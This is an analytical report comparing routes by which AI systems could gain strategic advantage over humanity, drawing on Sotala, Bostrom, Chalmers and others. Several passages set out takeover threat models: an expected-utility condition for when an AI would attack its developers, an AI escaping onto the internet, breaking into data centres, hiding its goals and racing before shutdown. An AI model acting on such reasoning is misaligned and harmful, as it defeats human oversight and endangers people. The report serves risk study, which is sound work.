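# How AI could gain strategic advantage: individual, collective and gradual takeoff compared

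## What the scenarios are and how they are compared

An artificial intelligence (AI) system would hold a strategic advantage over humanity if its technology, resources and other assets let it dominate the world, or cause a catastrophe that people could not prevent. Whether AI systems would use such an advantage against people depends on their goals. Researchers have proposed several ways they could gain it. Some expect one system to quickly become far more powerful than everything else. Others think a large population of AI systems could gain the advantage together even if none could alone, or that people will hand over control gradually, without any sudden event.

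Kaj Sotala, a researcher who worked on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later with funding from the Foundational Research Institute, collected these answers in a series of writings from 2016 to 2018. They yield five scenarios:

- Hardware overhang: computing power has outrun the software able to exploit it, and a new algorithm suddenly lets an AI run as thousands or millions of copies on machines that already exist.
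- Speed explosion: an AI designs faster hardware, runs on it, and so designs the next generation sooner.
- Intelligence explosion: an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a still smarter one.
- Collective takeoff: a community of AI systems that deal mainly with one another outgrows the human economy, although no member could have done so alone.
- Gradual shift of power: companies, governments and individuals transfer work, decisions and resources to AI systems until people no longer control the outcome.

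Takeoff is the process by which AI becomes much more capable than humanity. The overhang and the two explosions are mechanisms of individual takeoff, a rapid rise in the power of one AI system.

### Where the scheme comes from

The outline is older than the 2016 writings. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. They gave two separate reasons to expect danger. Society might come to rely on AGIs so heavily that they became ever harder to replace, or AGIs might abruptly become far more numerous or more intelligent through any of the three mechanisms of individual takeoff.

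Sotala's 2016 post *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* turned this into a list of four separate scenarios: the three individual mechanisms and the gradual shift. Sotala added the collective case in *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017), after reading the writer Magnus Vinding and the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, who both doubted that a single AI would do best by working alone. Sotala concluded only that "there may plausibly exist" a scenario in which AI systems at first gain most from trade with humans and later have little use for them.

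Sotala combined the two lists in "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk", which he lists as a chapter in the 2018 volume *AI Safety and Security*. It has since appeared in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024). The chapter covers individual takeoff and its three subtypes, collective takeoff, and the gradual shift. It also adds another source of power, which Sotala calls crucial capabilities. These are abilities in a single field, such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation, that are strong enough to overcome human defences in that field.

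An AI with the right crucial capabilities could take over the world without superintelligence, an intellect far above the human level across the board. In a blog summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala asks the reader to imagine an AGI that has only the abilities needed to take over the world, and so is mediocre at most things but just as dangerous. How much ability is enough depends on the world's defences, and sometimes little is needed. A person with authority over a nuclear arsenal, for example, can start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. The five scenarios describe how power builds up over time, while crucial capabilities concern what an AI would need to be able to do, so they are not a sixth scenario in the same sense. An AI could acquire a crucial capability during any of the five scenarios or well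 before any of them began.

Other papers divide the subject differently. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* cites Sotala's posts within a much larger taxonomy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews a range of newer schemes, including one that divides existential AI risks into "decisive" and "accumulative", and finds the choice of categories in this literature fairly subjective. That seems right. Sotala's list is useful mainly because it separates mechanisms that need different kinds of evidence.

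### Decisive and major strategic advantage

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages that would let an AI achieve complete world domination. Much of the earlier literature had assumed something similar without naming it. Sotala thought this condition was stronger than necessary for the argument, and defined a "major strategic advantage" as a level of advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He used an existing threshold for "catastrophic": serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths.

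His first reason for the new term was that an AI could cause a catastrophe without a decisive advantage. For example, it might attack human civilisation and destroy most of it, but be destroyed itself in the process. It would not have achieved domination, so it would never have had a decisive advantage.

Sotala sees two drawbacks to studying only decisive strategic advantage. First, if world domination turned out to be very unlikely, all the safety analysis would look irrelevant, even though much of it would still apply. Second, some defences might stop an AI from taking over the world but not from killing tens of millions of people. He grants that planning for the stronger opponent is the conservative choice, since anyone who could cope with an AI capable of world domination could probably cope with a weaker one. But he adds that a catastrophe short of domination could weaken institutions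 and make long-term planning harder, which would raise the chance that a later AI project goes wrong on a larger scale.

The weaker threshold raises a difficulty of its own. It is easy to see why an AI with hostile goals would act once it was sure to win, and much less easy to see why it would act when it might well lose. Sotala answers with a simple model from Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk. Let P be the probability that an attack succeeds, and U the value of each outcome by the AI's own goals. A rational AI would attack if

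P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation).

Solving for P gives the lowest chance of success at which attack is worthwhile:

P > [U(cooperation) − U(failure)] / [U(success) − U(failure)].

Suppose, using invented numbers, that success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and continued cooperation 60. The AI would then need better than a 60% chance of winning. If it expects its developers to shut it down, or a rival AI to take over first, cooperation might be worth only 5, and a chance just above 5% would be enough. This is why Sotala thinks an AI could turn on people long before it had a decisive advantage, especially if several competing AI systems existed and each had reason to move before the others. The AI in this model is assumed to be rational, and he notes that an irrational one might attack without good reason or fail to attack despite having one.

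### Speed, coordination and detectability

Sotala's summary table has five headings: the level of advantage, the capability at which an AI stops cooperating, the source of its capability, the way it gains autonomy, and the number of AIs. This report instead compares the five scenarios by their assumptions about speed, coordination and detectability, because each scenario depends on all three and evidence can count for or against them.

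The speed assumption is the time a scenario takes from the first visible change to an advantage that people cannot reverse. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen meanings that writers have given to "fast" and "slow". Bostrom measures the time from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly beyond humanity's combined intellect. He calls a takeoff fast if this takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. His measure does not suit a gradual shift of power, which might never involve a superintelligent system. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses economic growth instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. But an AI could gain a crucial capability while output hardly changed. Measuring up to the point of irreversibility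 avoids both problems, though that point is hard to date. The starting point is the first sign of the particular scenario, which need not be the creation of the AI, since a sudden takeoff can follow a long period of ordinary progress.

The coordination assumption covers how many AI systems must act together and whether they must intend to. Sotala treats any number of copies with the same goals as one AI, together with any specialised "worker" systems that it builds to serve those goals. A takeoff by a million copies running on surplus hardware is therefore individual if they share goals and collective if they do not. Sotala (2016), in *AI risk model*, admits that the difference between many collaborating AIs and one AI with many parts may be a matter of degree. The question of intent is easier. Systems that plan a takeover together need compatible goals and some way to communicate and keep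 agreements. Systems that merely prefer one another as trading partners need none of this to leave humans behind, and a company that automates its accounts department does not need to know that its competitors are doing the same.

Speed and coordination also affect each other. Sotala expects a takeoff of only a few months to favour a single AI, because competitors would have no time to catch up. He expects a long takeoff with open competition to produce many AIs. He lists other factors that could keep the number small, including a breakthrough that rivals find hard to reproduce, very large hardware requirements, and effective regulation.

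The detectability assumption concerns whether people could recognise a scenario while they could still stop it. Somebody must be able to observe the relevant change, understand what it means and act before the advantage becomes irreversible. People may meet some of these conditions but not others. A developer's staff may see a jump in capability that no government knows about. In a gradual shift, everyone can see the automation, but hardly anyone can say when control was lost. People may also recognise the danger and not respond. In Sotala's sketch of a gradual takeover, people know that letting AI systems run things is risky but carry on because the systems are profitable.

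Applied to the five scenarios, the definitions give the following first reading. The entries on detectability are inferences from how each mechanism works.

| Scenario | Speed | Coordination | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang | Sudden once the software exists | One AI, in many copies with shared goals | The hardware is in plain view; the new algorithm may not be |
| Speed explosion | Accelerating, up to the pace of automated manufacturing | One AI | Chip production leaves physical traces |
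| Intelligence explosion | Accelerating, at a pace set by software research | One AI and its successors | Could stay inside one developer's computers |
| Collective takeoff | Depends on how fast the AI community grows | Many AIs; a preference for dealing with each other may suffice | Growth is visible, but too quick to supervise in real time |
| Gradual shift of power | Years or decades | Many AIs, with no common plan | Each handover is visible; the loss of control may not be |

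### Disjunctive and conjunctive arguments

Sotala made his list in reply to a criticism of stories about AI takeover. These stories often depend on a sequence of events in which the AI escapes confinement, then becomes powerful enough to take over, and does so too quickly for anyone to notice. The critic concludes that the whole story is improbable because every event has to happen. Sotala replied that there are several possible sequences and that any one of them would be enough.

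An argument is conjunctive if the outcome requires all of several conditions, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* states that a conjunctive outcome is at most as likely as its least likely condition, and a disjunctive outcome is at least as likely as its most likely one. If five independent routes to catastrophe each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If catastrophe instead requires five independent steps, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all five occur is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

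With these invented numbers, the conjunctive story is more probable, so the form of an argument does not settle how likely its conclusion is. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* gives the example of ten required conditions at 99% each, which, if they are independent, still have about a 90% chance of all holding. One can also usually turn one form into the other. If catastrophe could come by any of five routes, for example, avoiding it requires all five to fail. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, has modelled the risk from power-seeking AI as a conjunction, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes AI catastrophe as disjunctive because he thinks success requires many things to go right.

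The 23% figure also depends heavily on the five scenarios being independent, which is a poor assumption. All of them require highly capable AI systems, and several would become more likely together if research turned out to be easy to automate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some shared condition holds, that each scenario then has an independent 50% chance, and that none can happen without the condition. Each scenario still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 10%, less than half the earlier figure. If the scenarios always occurred together, it would be 5%, and if no two could ever occur together, 25%. Adding scenarios therefore strengthens the argument only to the extent that they can succeed for different reasons. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* lists speed, mathematical ability and easy scaling with hardware as advantages that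 would each be enough for a scientifically capable AI to outperform humans quickly. The same caution applies to this list, because all three advantages presuppose that somebody has built such an AI.

Sotala builds on a fault tree by the risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum. A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to trace a failure back to its causes. In this one, a catastrophe requires both that an AI gains a decisive advantage and that its actions are unsafe. Sotala expands the branch about capability, where any one of several routes is enough, and sets aside the branch about values. So even if some AI is likely to gain a decisive advantage, a catastrophe is not necessarily likely, because the AI's actions would also have to be unsafe.

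One scenario can also contribute to another. Sotala describes how faster hardware would shorten the search for better algorithms, and how more efficient algorithms would let the same machines run more copies. When a scenario that has already given an AI an advantage leads to a second one, the advantage is likely to grow, but the chance that at least one scenario occurs stays the same. An incomplete scenario can raise that chance if it helps another to happen. For example, a hardware overhang too small to give any AI an advantage by itself might supply the computing power that an intelligence explosion lacked. Sotala also notes that an AI that had gained power gradually could later find a way to make itself far more capable, and would begin that takeoff with the resources people had already given it.

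## The argument that one AI system could pull ahead

One AI system can gain a strategic advantage alone only if its abilities multiply faster than anyone else can respond. Sotala and Yampolskiy distinguish the three mechanisms of individual takeoff by what each one increases. A hardware overhang increases the quantity of hardware an AI can use, a speed explosion increases the quality of that hardware, and an intelligence explosion increases the quality of the software.

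### Hardware overhang

The idea of a hardware overhang came out of an argument about when human-level AI will arrive. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) attributes versions of this argument to the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and the novelist Vernor Vinge. The argument is that computers more powerful than a human brain will become cheap within a few decades, and somebody will probably write human-level AI software within two decades after that, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Critics usually reply that having cheap hardware doesn't mean anyone will know how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg considered what would follow if software did turn out to be the limit.

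Anders Sandberg gives their answer in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the talk. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its developers can afford. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, and further growth will have to wait for new hardware. If software is the last requirement, hardware will have improved for years beyond what one human-level AI needs. The developers can then run many copies at once, or a faster or larger version. So a pessimist about AI software should expect human-level AI to come late and the takeoff to be very abrupt. Sandberg finds it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

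One argument for a software limit was that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, while AI had improved far less. Sandberg suspected that AI research depends on insights and experiments that have to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year could not match 1,000 working for ten. That judgement dates from 2010, before developers trained today's large models, so it is weak evidence about which limit applies now.

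To gauge how large an overhang could be, Sotala and Yampolskiy compared supercomputers with the brain. Moravec had put the brain's capacity at about 10¹⁴ operations a second and Bostrom at about 10¹⁷, while the fastest supercomputer of November 2012 performed about 10¹⁶. That machine could have run a hundred minds by Moravec's estimate but less than one by Bostrom's. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that the units for brains and computers are not directly comparable.

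It is easier to start from the AI system itself. Suppose a developer trains a model on a cluster that performs 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A hundred days are 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster supplies about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Suppose also that the finished model needs 2 × 10¹² operations to produce one token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word, and that a working copy produces 50 tokens a second. Each copy then uses 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the number of copies the cluster can run is

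(1.16 × 10¹⁹) / 10¹⁴ ≈ 116,000.

The inputs are invented, and the number of copies would be lower if the cluster ran finished models less efficiently than it trained them. But training takes so much more computation than running one copy that the conclusion would hold even if the inputs were far off. When training ends, the developer can go from no copies to tens of thousands without buying more chips. For comparison, Solomonoff thought in 1985 that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for advancing computer science.

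Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that every improvement to the software could then spread quickly to all the copies, which might take over a growing share of human work. They also suggest that an AI with some money could rent far more computing power for a short period than it could afford to own, and that an AI without money might break into other people's machines. The Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 computers within half an hour, and studies' estimates of the size of the largest networks of hijacked machines range from a few thousand to 350,000. But an ordinary computer could not run a model as large as the one in the example, so such an AI would have to break into data centres.

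The main objection is that there may be no spare hardware to exploit. According to *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, an overhang requires hardware that "can be diverted" to the new AI. But AI companies now compete for chips and leave few idle. The same doubt appears in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: if hardware is cheap and useful, developers will already have exploited it on the way to human-level AI, and an overhang could be used up only once anyway. Another participant replied that an AI might have to pass some threshold before it could use the extra resources, but conceded that the threshold would then need explaining.

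Heavy demand weakens the case, but a busy cluster can still provide an overhang. The training cluster becomes free when training ends, and the developer can move other machines from an older model to the new one. Those machines stop doing the older model's work, so the net gain is the difference between what the two models can do on the same hardware. A slightly better model is an ordinary product upgrade, but if the new model can do research that the old one could not do at all, the developer suddenly has a large new research staff. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly argue that a long series of 1% improvements would give a much more gradual transition than a single step from a chimpanzee's level to a human's.

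A sudden gain in software efficiency could let a developer run many more copies of a system without any idle hardware. If a new algorithm cut the compute needed per token tenfold, the cluster in the example could run 1.16 million copies. If developers made the same gain in small steps over several years, customers would use the added capacity and competitors would adopt similar improvements along the way. The danger therefore depends on how much of the gain comes at once and how long only one developer has it.

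*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to model disagreements about AI risk, links the size of the jump to the number of breakthroughs still missing. If many remain, the last one will probably add little. The exception is a case of "missing gears", where the rest of the system does almost nothing until the last part is in place. A likely example is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of an entire brain, because an emulation that is 99% complete would presumably have far less than 99% of the abilities. Present AI systems have been useful at every stage of their development, which is some evidence that they do not have a missing gear.

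An overhang allows one very fast jump, which takes as long as copying software onto machines. Further growth then needs new hardware or a different mechanism. The jump requires little coordination because copies of one model start with the same goals, although they would have to keep those goals while doing different jobs. It would be hard to detect in advance, because inspectors can count chips but cannot tell from the count that an algorithm now needs a tenth of the computing power. Sandberg also worried that a late breakthrough would come after most people had stopped expecting it, and that hardly anyone would pay to maintain protections against something so unlikely.

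### Speed explosion

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) contains an early version of the speed explosion. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff argued that once artificial computer scientists were as numerous as human ones, the cost would halve every two years instead. Cheaper computing would then make more artificial scientists affordable, and they would make computing cheaper still. On one set of assumptions, his equations reached infinity after about 11 years. He warned that such infinities usually mean the equations are no longer valid, but he still thought the research community was very likely to grow a hundredfold in that time.

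In Solomonoff's argument, the number of artificial scientists grows. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), credits Solomonoff with the argument but presents a version in which the scientists also think faster. Chalmers quotes a 1996 statement of this version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In that statement, computing speed doubles every two "subjective years of work", meaning years as the designers experience them. Once the designers are AI systems running on the computers they design, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next one year, and the one after that six months.

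If the first design takes 24 months and each generation doubles thinking speed, the total design time for all generations is

24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 / (1 − ½) = 48 months.

An unlimited number of generations would fit into four years, half of which would go on the first one. But somebody has to make the chips. Suppose manufacturing adds a fixed six months to every generation, however quickly the AI thinks. The time needed for n generations is then

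6n + 48 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) months.

The second term still cannot exceed 48, but the first grows without limit, so there is no longer a date by which every generation would be finished.

| Generation | Speed relative to the start | Months elapsed, design only | Months elapsed with manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 30 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 48 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 60 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 69 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 76.5 |
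| 10 | 1,024 | just under 48 | about 108 |

Even with the delay, the AI becomes about a thousand times faster in nine years. At the original pace of 30 months per generation, the same ten generations would have taken 25 years. Design time soon becomes negligible, and speed then doubles about every six months, which is as fast as the factories allow. The fixed delay therefore prevents speed from becoming infinite in a finite time, but the AI could still improve too fast for people to keep up.

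The objection to the simple version is that a faster designer does not make physical work faster. The writer Kevin Kelly argues that even much faster thinking would not speed up progress greatly, because slower processes would soon hold it back. Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that an AI which needs people to produce its hardware can go no faster than those people, and that a rapid speed explosion requires largely automated manufacturing. They reply that companies may have automated most of it by the time AGI exists. In the example, if each generation also cut manufacturing time by a fifth, manufacturing would add only 30 months in total, and the total time would again have a limit, now 78 months. But these cuts could not continue for long, because extra thinking can shorten chemical processes, tests and the construction of new plants only so far.

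The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel are more optimistic. Their paper *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* tries to refute a list of possible bottlenecks drawn up by Sandberg, which includes investment, gathering experimental data, and available hardware. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Loosemore and Goertzel's suggestion that a shortage of capable researchers holds companies back more than any limit on physical experiments. This may be true of today's companies, but if a company's researchers suddenly worked a thousand times faster, they would run out of experimental results almost at once, and physical experiments would become the bottleneck.

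Chalmers also notes that the laws of physics prevent speed from increasing forever, but he thinks human brains are probably nowhere near the limit. By the time the explosion stopped, the AI could be far faster than any person.

All three assumptions depend on manufacturing. A speed explosion would probably take years, at least until factories ran with little human labour. One AI could do all the design work, but it would depend on suppliers of materials, machinery and electricity, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. A speed explosion would also be the easiest of the three mechanisms to observe, because new plants and large equipment orders are hard to hide. People might still misread what they saw, because a company that released much faster chips every six months would look like a great commercial success.

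### Intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good stated the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, in a passage that Chalmers quotes. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would be "left far behind".

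Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, and does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence. A chess program that runs twice as fast finds the same move in half the time, whereas a better program may find a move that the first one would have rejected however long it ran. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, although Chalmers thinks they would work particularly well together.

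One practical difference is that better software can run on existing machines. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers AI that automates AI research and then improves model architectures, training methods, data and the tools around a model. Forethought notes that this progress could be especially rapid because chip manufacturing would not hold it back.

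Chalmers breaks Good's argument into steps. Suppose people create the first AI that is more intelligent than they are. Because of its greater intelligence, the AI can create a system that people could not, and that system exceeds the AI by at least the same ratio as the AI exceeds people. If the same holds for each new system, and nothing stops them from using their abilities, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would be a hundred times higher after 49 generations.

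The crucial premise is what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. A first gain of 10% might lead to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%. If the gains kept halving, intelligence would never rise by more than about 21% in total.

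The argument depends on how much additional intelligence a system gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself, which Yudkowsky (2013) calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He expects high returns because an AI that could edit itself could also improve the process by which it improves. In contrast, natural selection improved the human brain while the process of selection stayed essentially the same, and people have never been able to rewrite the basic workings of their own minds.

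Chalmers offers two replies to the worry about diminishing returns. First, small differences in ability can produce large differences in what people design, as when Alan Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person invented nothing comparable. Second, even a limited gain in intelligence would have large effects if combined with a large gain in speed. The second reply is stronger, because the first relies on an example from the birth of a new field, when one person could still make great discoveries, and is weak evidence about returns after thousands of researchers have found the easier improvements. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions without enough support, and that the leading philosophical defences do not overcome this objection.

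Bostrom expresses the same dispute as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, whether people or the system itself supplies it. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Intelligence grows twice as fast if effort doubles while recalcitrance stays the same, but no faster if both double. Bostrom gives no units for these quantities, so the ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance helps to organise the argument but cannot be used on its own to make predictions.

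Bostrom expects effort to rise when AI reaches roughly human level and attracts more interest and investment. Later, the system may reach what he calls the crossover, the point after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. Every gain then increases the effort behind the next one. He also sees several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Developers might be missing only one key insight, a capable system could quickly read much of what humanity has written, and a project could buy more hardware. He concludes that a takeoff lasting anywhere from minutes to years is more likely than one lasting decades.

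*Superintelligence 6* gives an example of a useful tool that is far from the crossover. Suppose Google made its search engine 10% faster for finding things. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their working time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. The post identifies the most controversial step in Bostrom's case as the assumption that progress would already be explosive before the crossover, or that the crossover would come soon after human-level AI. The Google example supports this choice, because it shows that a system can be very useful to its developers long before it supplies most of the effort that improves it.

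In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall (2017) disputes the other half of the ratio, recalcitrance, which is the difficulty of making a system more intelligent. A system that makes the easy improvements first may find the remaining ones harder and harder. If the difficulty grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, it cancels out the gains in the system's ability to improve itself, and intelligence rises at a steady pace instead of exploding. Bostrom does discuss rising recalcitrance, although Benthall says he does not. Bostrom expects it for several other ways of raising intelligence, such as better nutrition and public health, but finds the recalcitrance of AI algorithms hard to judge.

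Benthall then examines one ability in detail, predicting events from data. A system could improve by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or obtaining better data. But its accuracy cannot improve once its calculations are exact, its hardware limits its speed, it cannot choose better starting assumptions without evidence, and the data must come from outside. He infers that self-modification alone would not produce an explosion, though he grants that the argument is not decisive.

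The ceiling on accuracy matters only if systems are near it, and for most real problems a perfect calculation is far beyond any computer. Better approximations could therefore bring large gains before that limit had any effect. The point about data is harder to answer. To find out which designs work better, an AI would have to test them, and tests take time and computing power even when no factory is involved.

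An intelligence explosion might also fail to bring strategic advantage. An AI might repeatedly improve its own programming ability, but the abilities that bring power include science, persuasion and war. Chalmers points out that these would grow explosively only if they improved along with programming. He suspects that enough of them would, partly because a system that lacked an ability might be able to build another system that had it. That is plausible for science but less clear for war and politics, where an AI would have few opportunities to practise first.

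The speed of an intelligence explosion would depend on software research, but also on fixed delays such as training time. If every generation needed a 100-day training run, as in the copy-count example, there could be only three or four generations a year, no matter how well the AI designed them. Improvements that did not require retraining, such as better tools around a model, could come much faster.

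This mechanism requires coordination only between one AI and its successors, but each generation has to hand over its position to a more intelligent one. Chalmers notes that an AI might decline if it realised that a successor would not serve its interests. An AI that could not ensure its successor shared its goals would face the same problem that people face with AI.

The company where an intelligence explosion began could also find it hard to recognise. Sotala and Yampolskiy explain that the work humans still do limits the pace of research. If the automated part takes almost no time, automating half of the research doubles its pace, while automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. The developers might therefore see modest improvements for years and conclude that they had plenty of time, although most of the acceleration would come with the last few tasks. Sotala and Yampolskiy also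 describe a takeoff that stays gradual for ten years, until a hardware breakthrough makes it abrupt.

### One system against everyone else

An AI that grew in any of these ways might not need allies. It could fill every role with copies of itself or specialised systems built to serve its goals, and would not have to pay them or bargain over the results. Solomonoff thought it would also use its resources better than a group could. Two scientists working more or less independently produce about twice as much as one, and more if they communicate well, but they communicate mostly through speech, which carries little information. The parts of one large machine would have rapid access to everything the other parts contained, so he expected a machine with n times the processing capacity to be much more than n times as productive. Hall and Vinding disagree because they think a whole society produces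 capability through specialisation and trade. At first, even a very capable AI would need power stations and chip factories run by people.

To pull ahead, one AI system would also have to grow faster than its competitors. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that one system would outgrow the rest of the world across a broad range of tasks. He does not dispute that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's. But the rest of the world includes any rival systems and people with AI tools of their own, and if their abilities grew as fast as the system's, its relative position would not change.

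Rapid growth can still turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose one project is six months ahead of the next. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. But the lead has to last, and followers could shorten it by copying a published method, stealing the software or hiring away the people who understand it.

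*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* lists conditions that affect whether one AI project can stay ahead. A sudden jump in capability favours a single leader, because one project will presumably make the jump first. High fixed costs keep the number of competitors small. If AI systems can easily exchange knowledge and improvements to their code, progress is more likely to spread. The analysis also shows that an intelligence explosion need not produce a single winner. By its reading, Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion and one or a few dominant systems. Christiano also expects an intelligence explosion, but without a sudden jump beforehand and with many comparably powerful systems. Hanson expects many systems and no intelligence explosion, although he thinks the economy might double every few weeks or months.

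The order in which AIs arrive also matters. Chalmers considers the claim that a single superhuman AI determined to build greater ones would make superintelligence inevitable. He thinks this may be right if that AI is the first of its kind, but if others already exist, they might control it and prevent it from going further.

How far ahead an AI needs to be also depends on its goals. Sotala suggests that an AI which turns against its developers might seek only more autonomy and the means to stop a stronger AI from taking over. It would not have to be the most capable system in the world to achieve that.

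The faster an AI gains power, the less it needs secrecy. A 2020 blog summary of a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* quotes him on a takeoff that lasts minutes, hours or days: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." An AI that rose this quickly would gain little from hiding, because people would have no time to respond and could rely only on preparations they had already made. Secrecy would matter more over months or years, when people could investigate, restrict the AI's access to computers or shut it down, and rivals could copy its methods.

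A longer rise also gives people more chances to discover what is happening. If, for illustration, they had a 2% chance of uncovering the plan each week, their chance of finding out would be about 4% over two weeks and about 88% over two years. In Sotala's version of the classic takeover, the AI escapes onto the internet and secretly gathers influence and resources before it strikes. Keeping this secret becomes harder the longer it takes.

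An AI that gained power slowly could work openly for paying customers and become more capable with each new version, as commercial AI systems already do. Its abilities would then be public, and it would need to hide only its goals and, if it wanted to stay ahead of its rivals, the methods behind its progress.

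## The argument that many AI systems could gain the advantage together

In his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, Magnus Vinding argues that an AI would have to match a whole society before it could overpower humanity, because human power comes mostly from what people share. He therefore thinks it is wrong to compare one mind with another, as the case for a single dominant AI mostly does.

### Matching a society

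Vinding treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Sotala explains that on this view, intelligence largely consists of having tools, in a broad sense. Some tools are in the brain, such as the ability to process language, and some are in the rest of the body, such as vocal cords. People also use physical devices, ideas they learned from others, and an economy in which strangers make what they need. Most people can easily buy a laptop or a pencil, though nobody could build either one alone.

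In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) attributes the present gap between humans and chimpanzees to symbolic language and to technology that each generation improves. His main example is a tribe of thirty humans who have inherited no knowledge or tools, and who he thinks would have about as little control over the Earth as thirty chimpanzees. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn science as people do now, but a culture that could teach it took thousands of years to develop. If so, a better brain did not bring dominance by itself, and a better AI "brain" might not either.

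In a comment on Sotala's post, however, Vadim Kosoy points out that an AI would start with all the knowledge humanity has already accumulated available to it. The time people took to build up that knowledge is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI would need to absorb it. Kosoy adds that a society's abilities grow much more slowly than its size, because communication and coordination take effort, so a single AI might still surpass all of humanity.

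Vinding's second argument, in *When Machines Improve Machines* (2020), is about feedback loops. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who describes the chip maker Intel as a superintelligence that already improves itself. Intel's engineers design new chips on computers that contain its earlier ones, yet the company's growth has slowed. Vinding adds that hardware and energy would soon limit progress even if a million times as many agents suddenly began writing software. On this view, whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the whole economy can grow explosively.

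The Intel example is weaker than it looks, because better chips do not make Intel's engineers think faster, but they would speed up the thinking of AI systems that do research. The point about hardware and energy is still valid.

### The economic version

J. Storrs Hall made a similar case from economics in *Engineering Utopia*, a 2008 workshop paper for AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence. While one AI improves itself, the rest of the economy is working on the same improvements. Hall concludes that the AI should concentrate on whatever it does best and buy the rest.

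Suppose an AI has ten components, and a year's work can improve either one of them by 10% or all ten by 1% each. If ten such AIs each worked on a different component and traded the results, each AI would be 10% better in all ten components after a year. An AI that refused to trade could improve all ten by only 1%.

But one AI could get the same result by running ten copies of itself and giving each a component. Specialisation gives the AI a reason to trade only when outsiders can supply something it cannot produce cheaply itself. At first they could supply much of what it needs, including chips, electricity, data and other companies' methods.

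Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, gives another reason to expect a community. An individual researcher can become so set in one way of thinking that they stop making progress, whereas a scientific community can try many approaches and eventually find one that works. Hall infers that unlimited self-improvement needs a community of AIs as able as research scientists, so a takeoff would be slower than many writers feared. This argument also doesn't settle whether the members could be copies of one another, though they would have to differ enough in outlook to avoid one another's mistakes.

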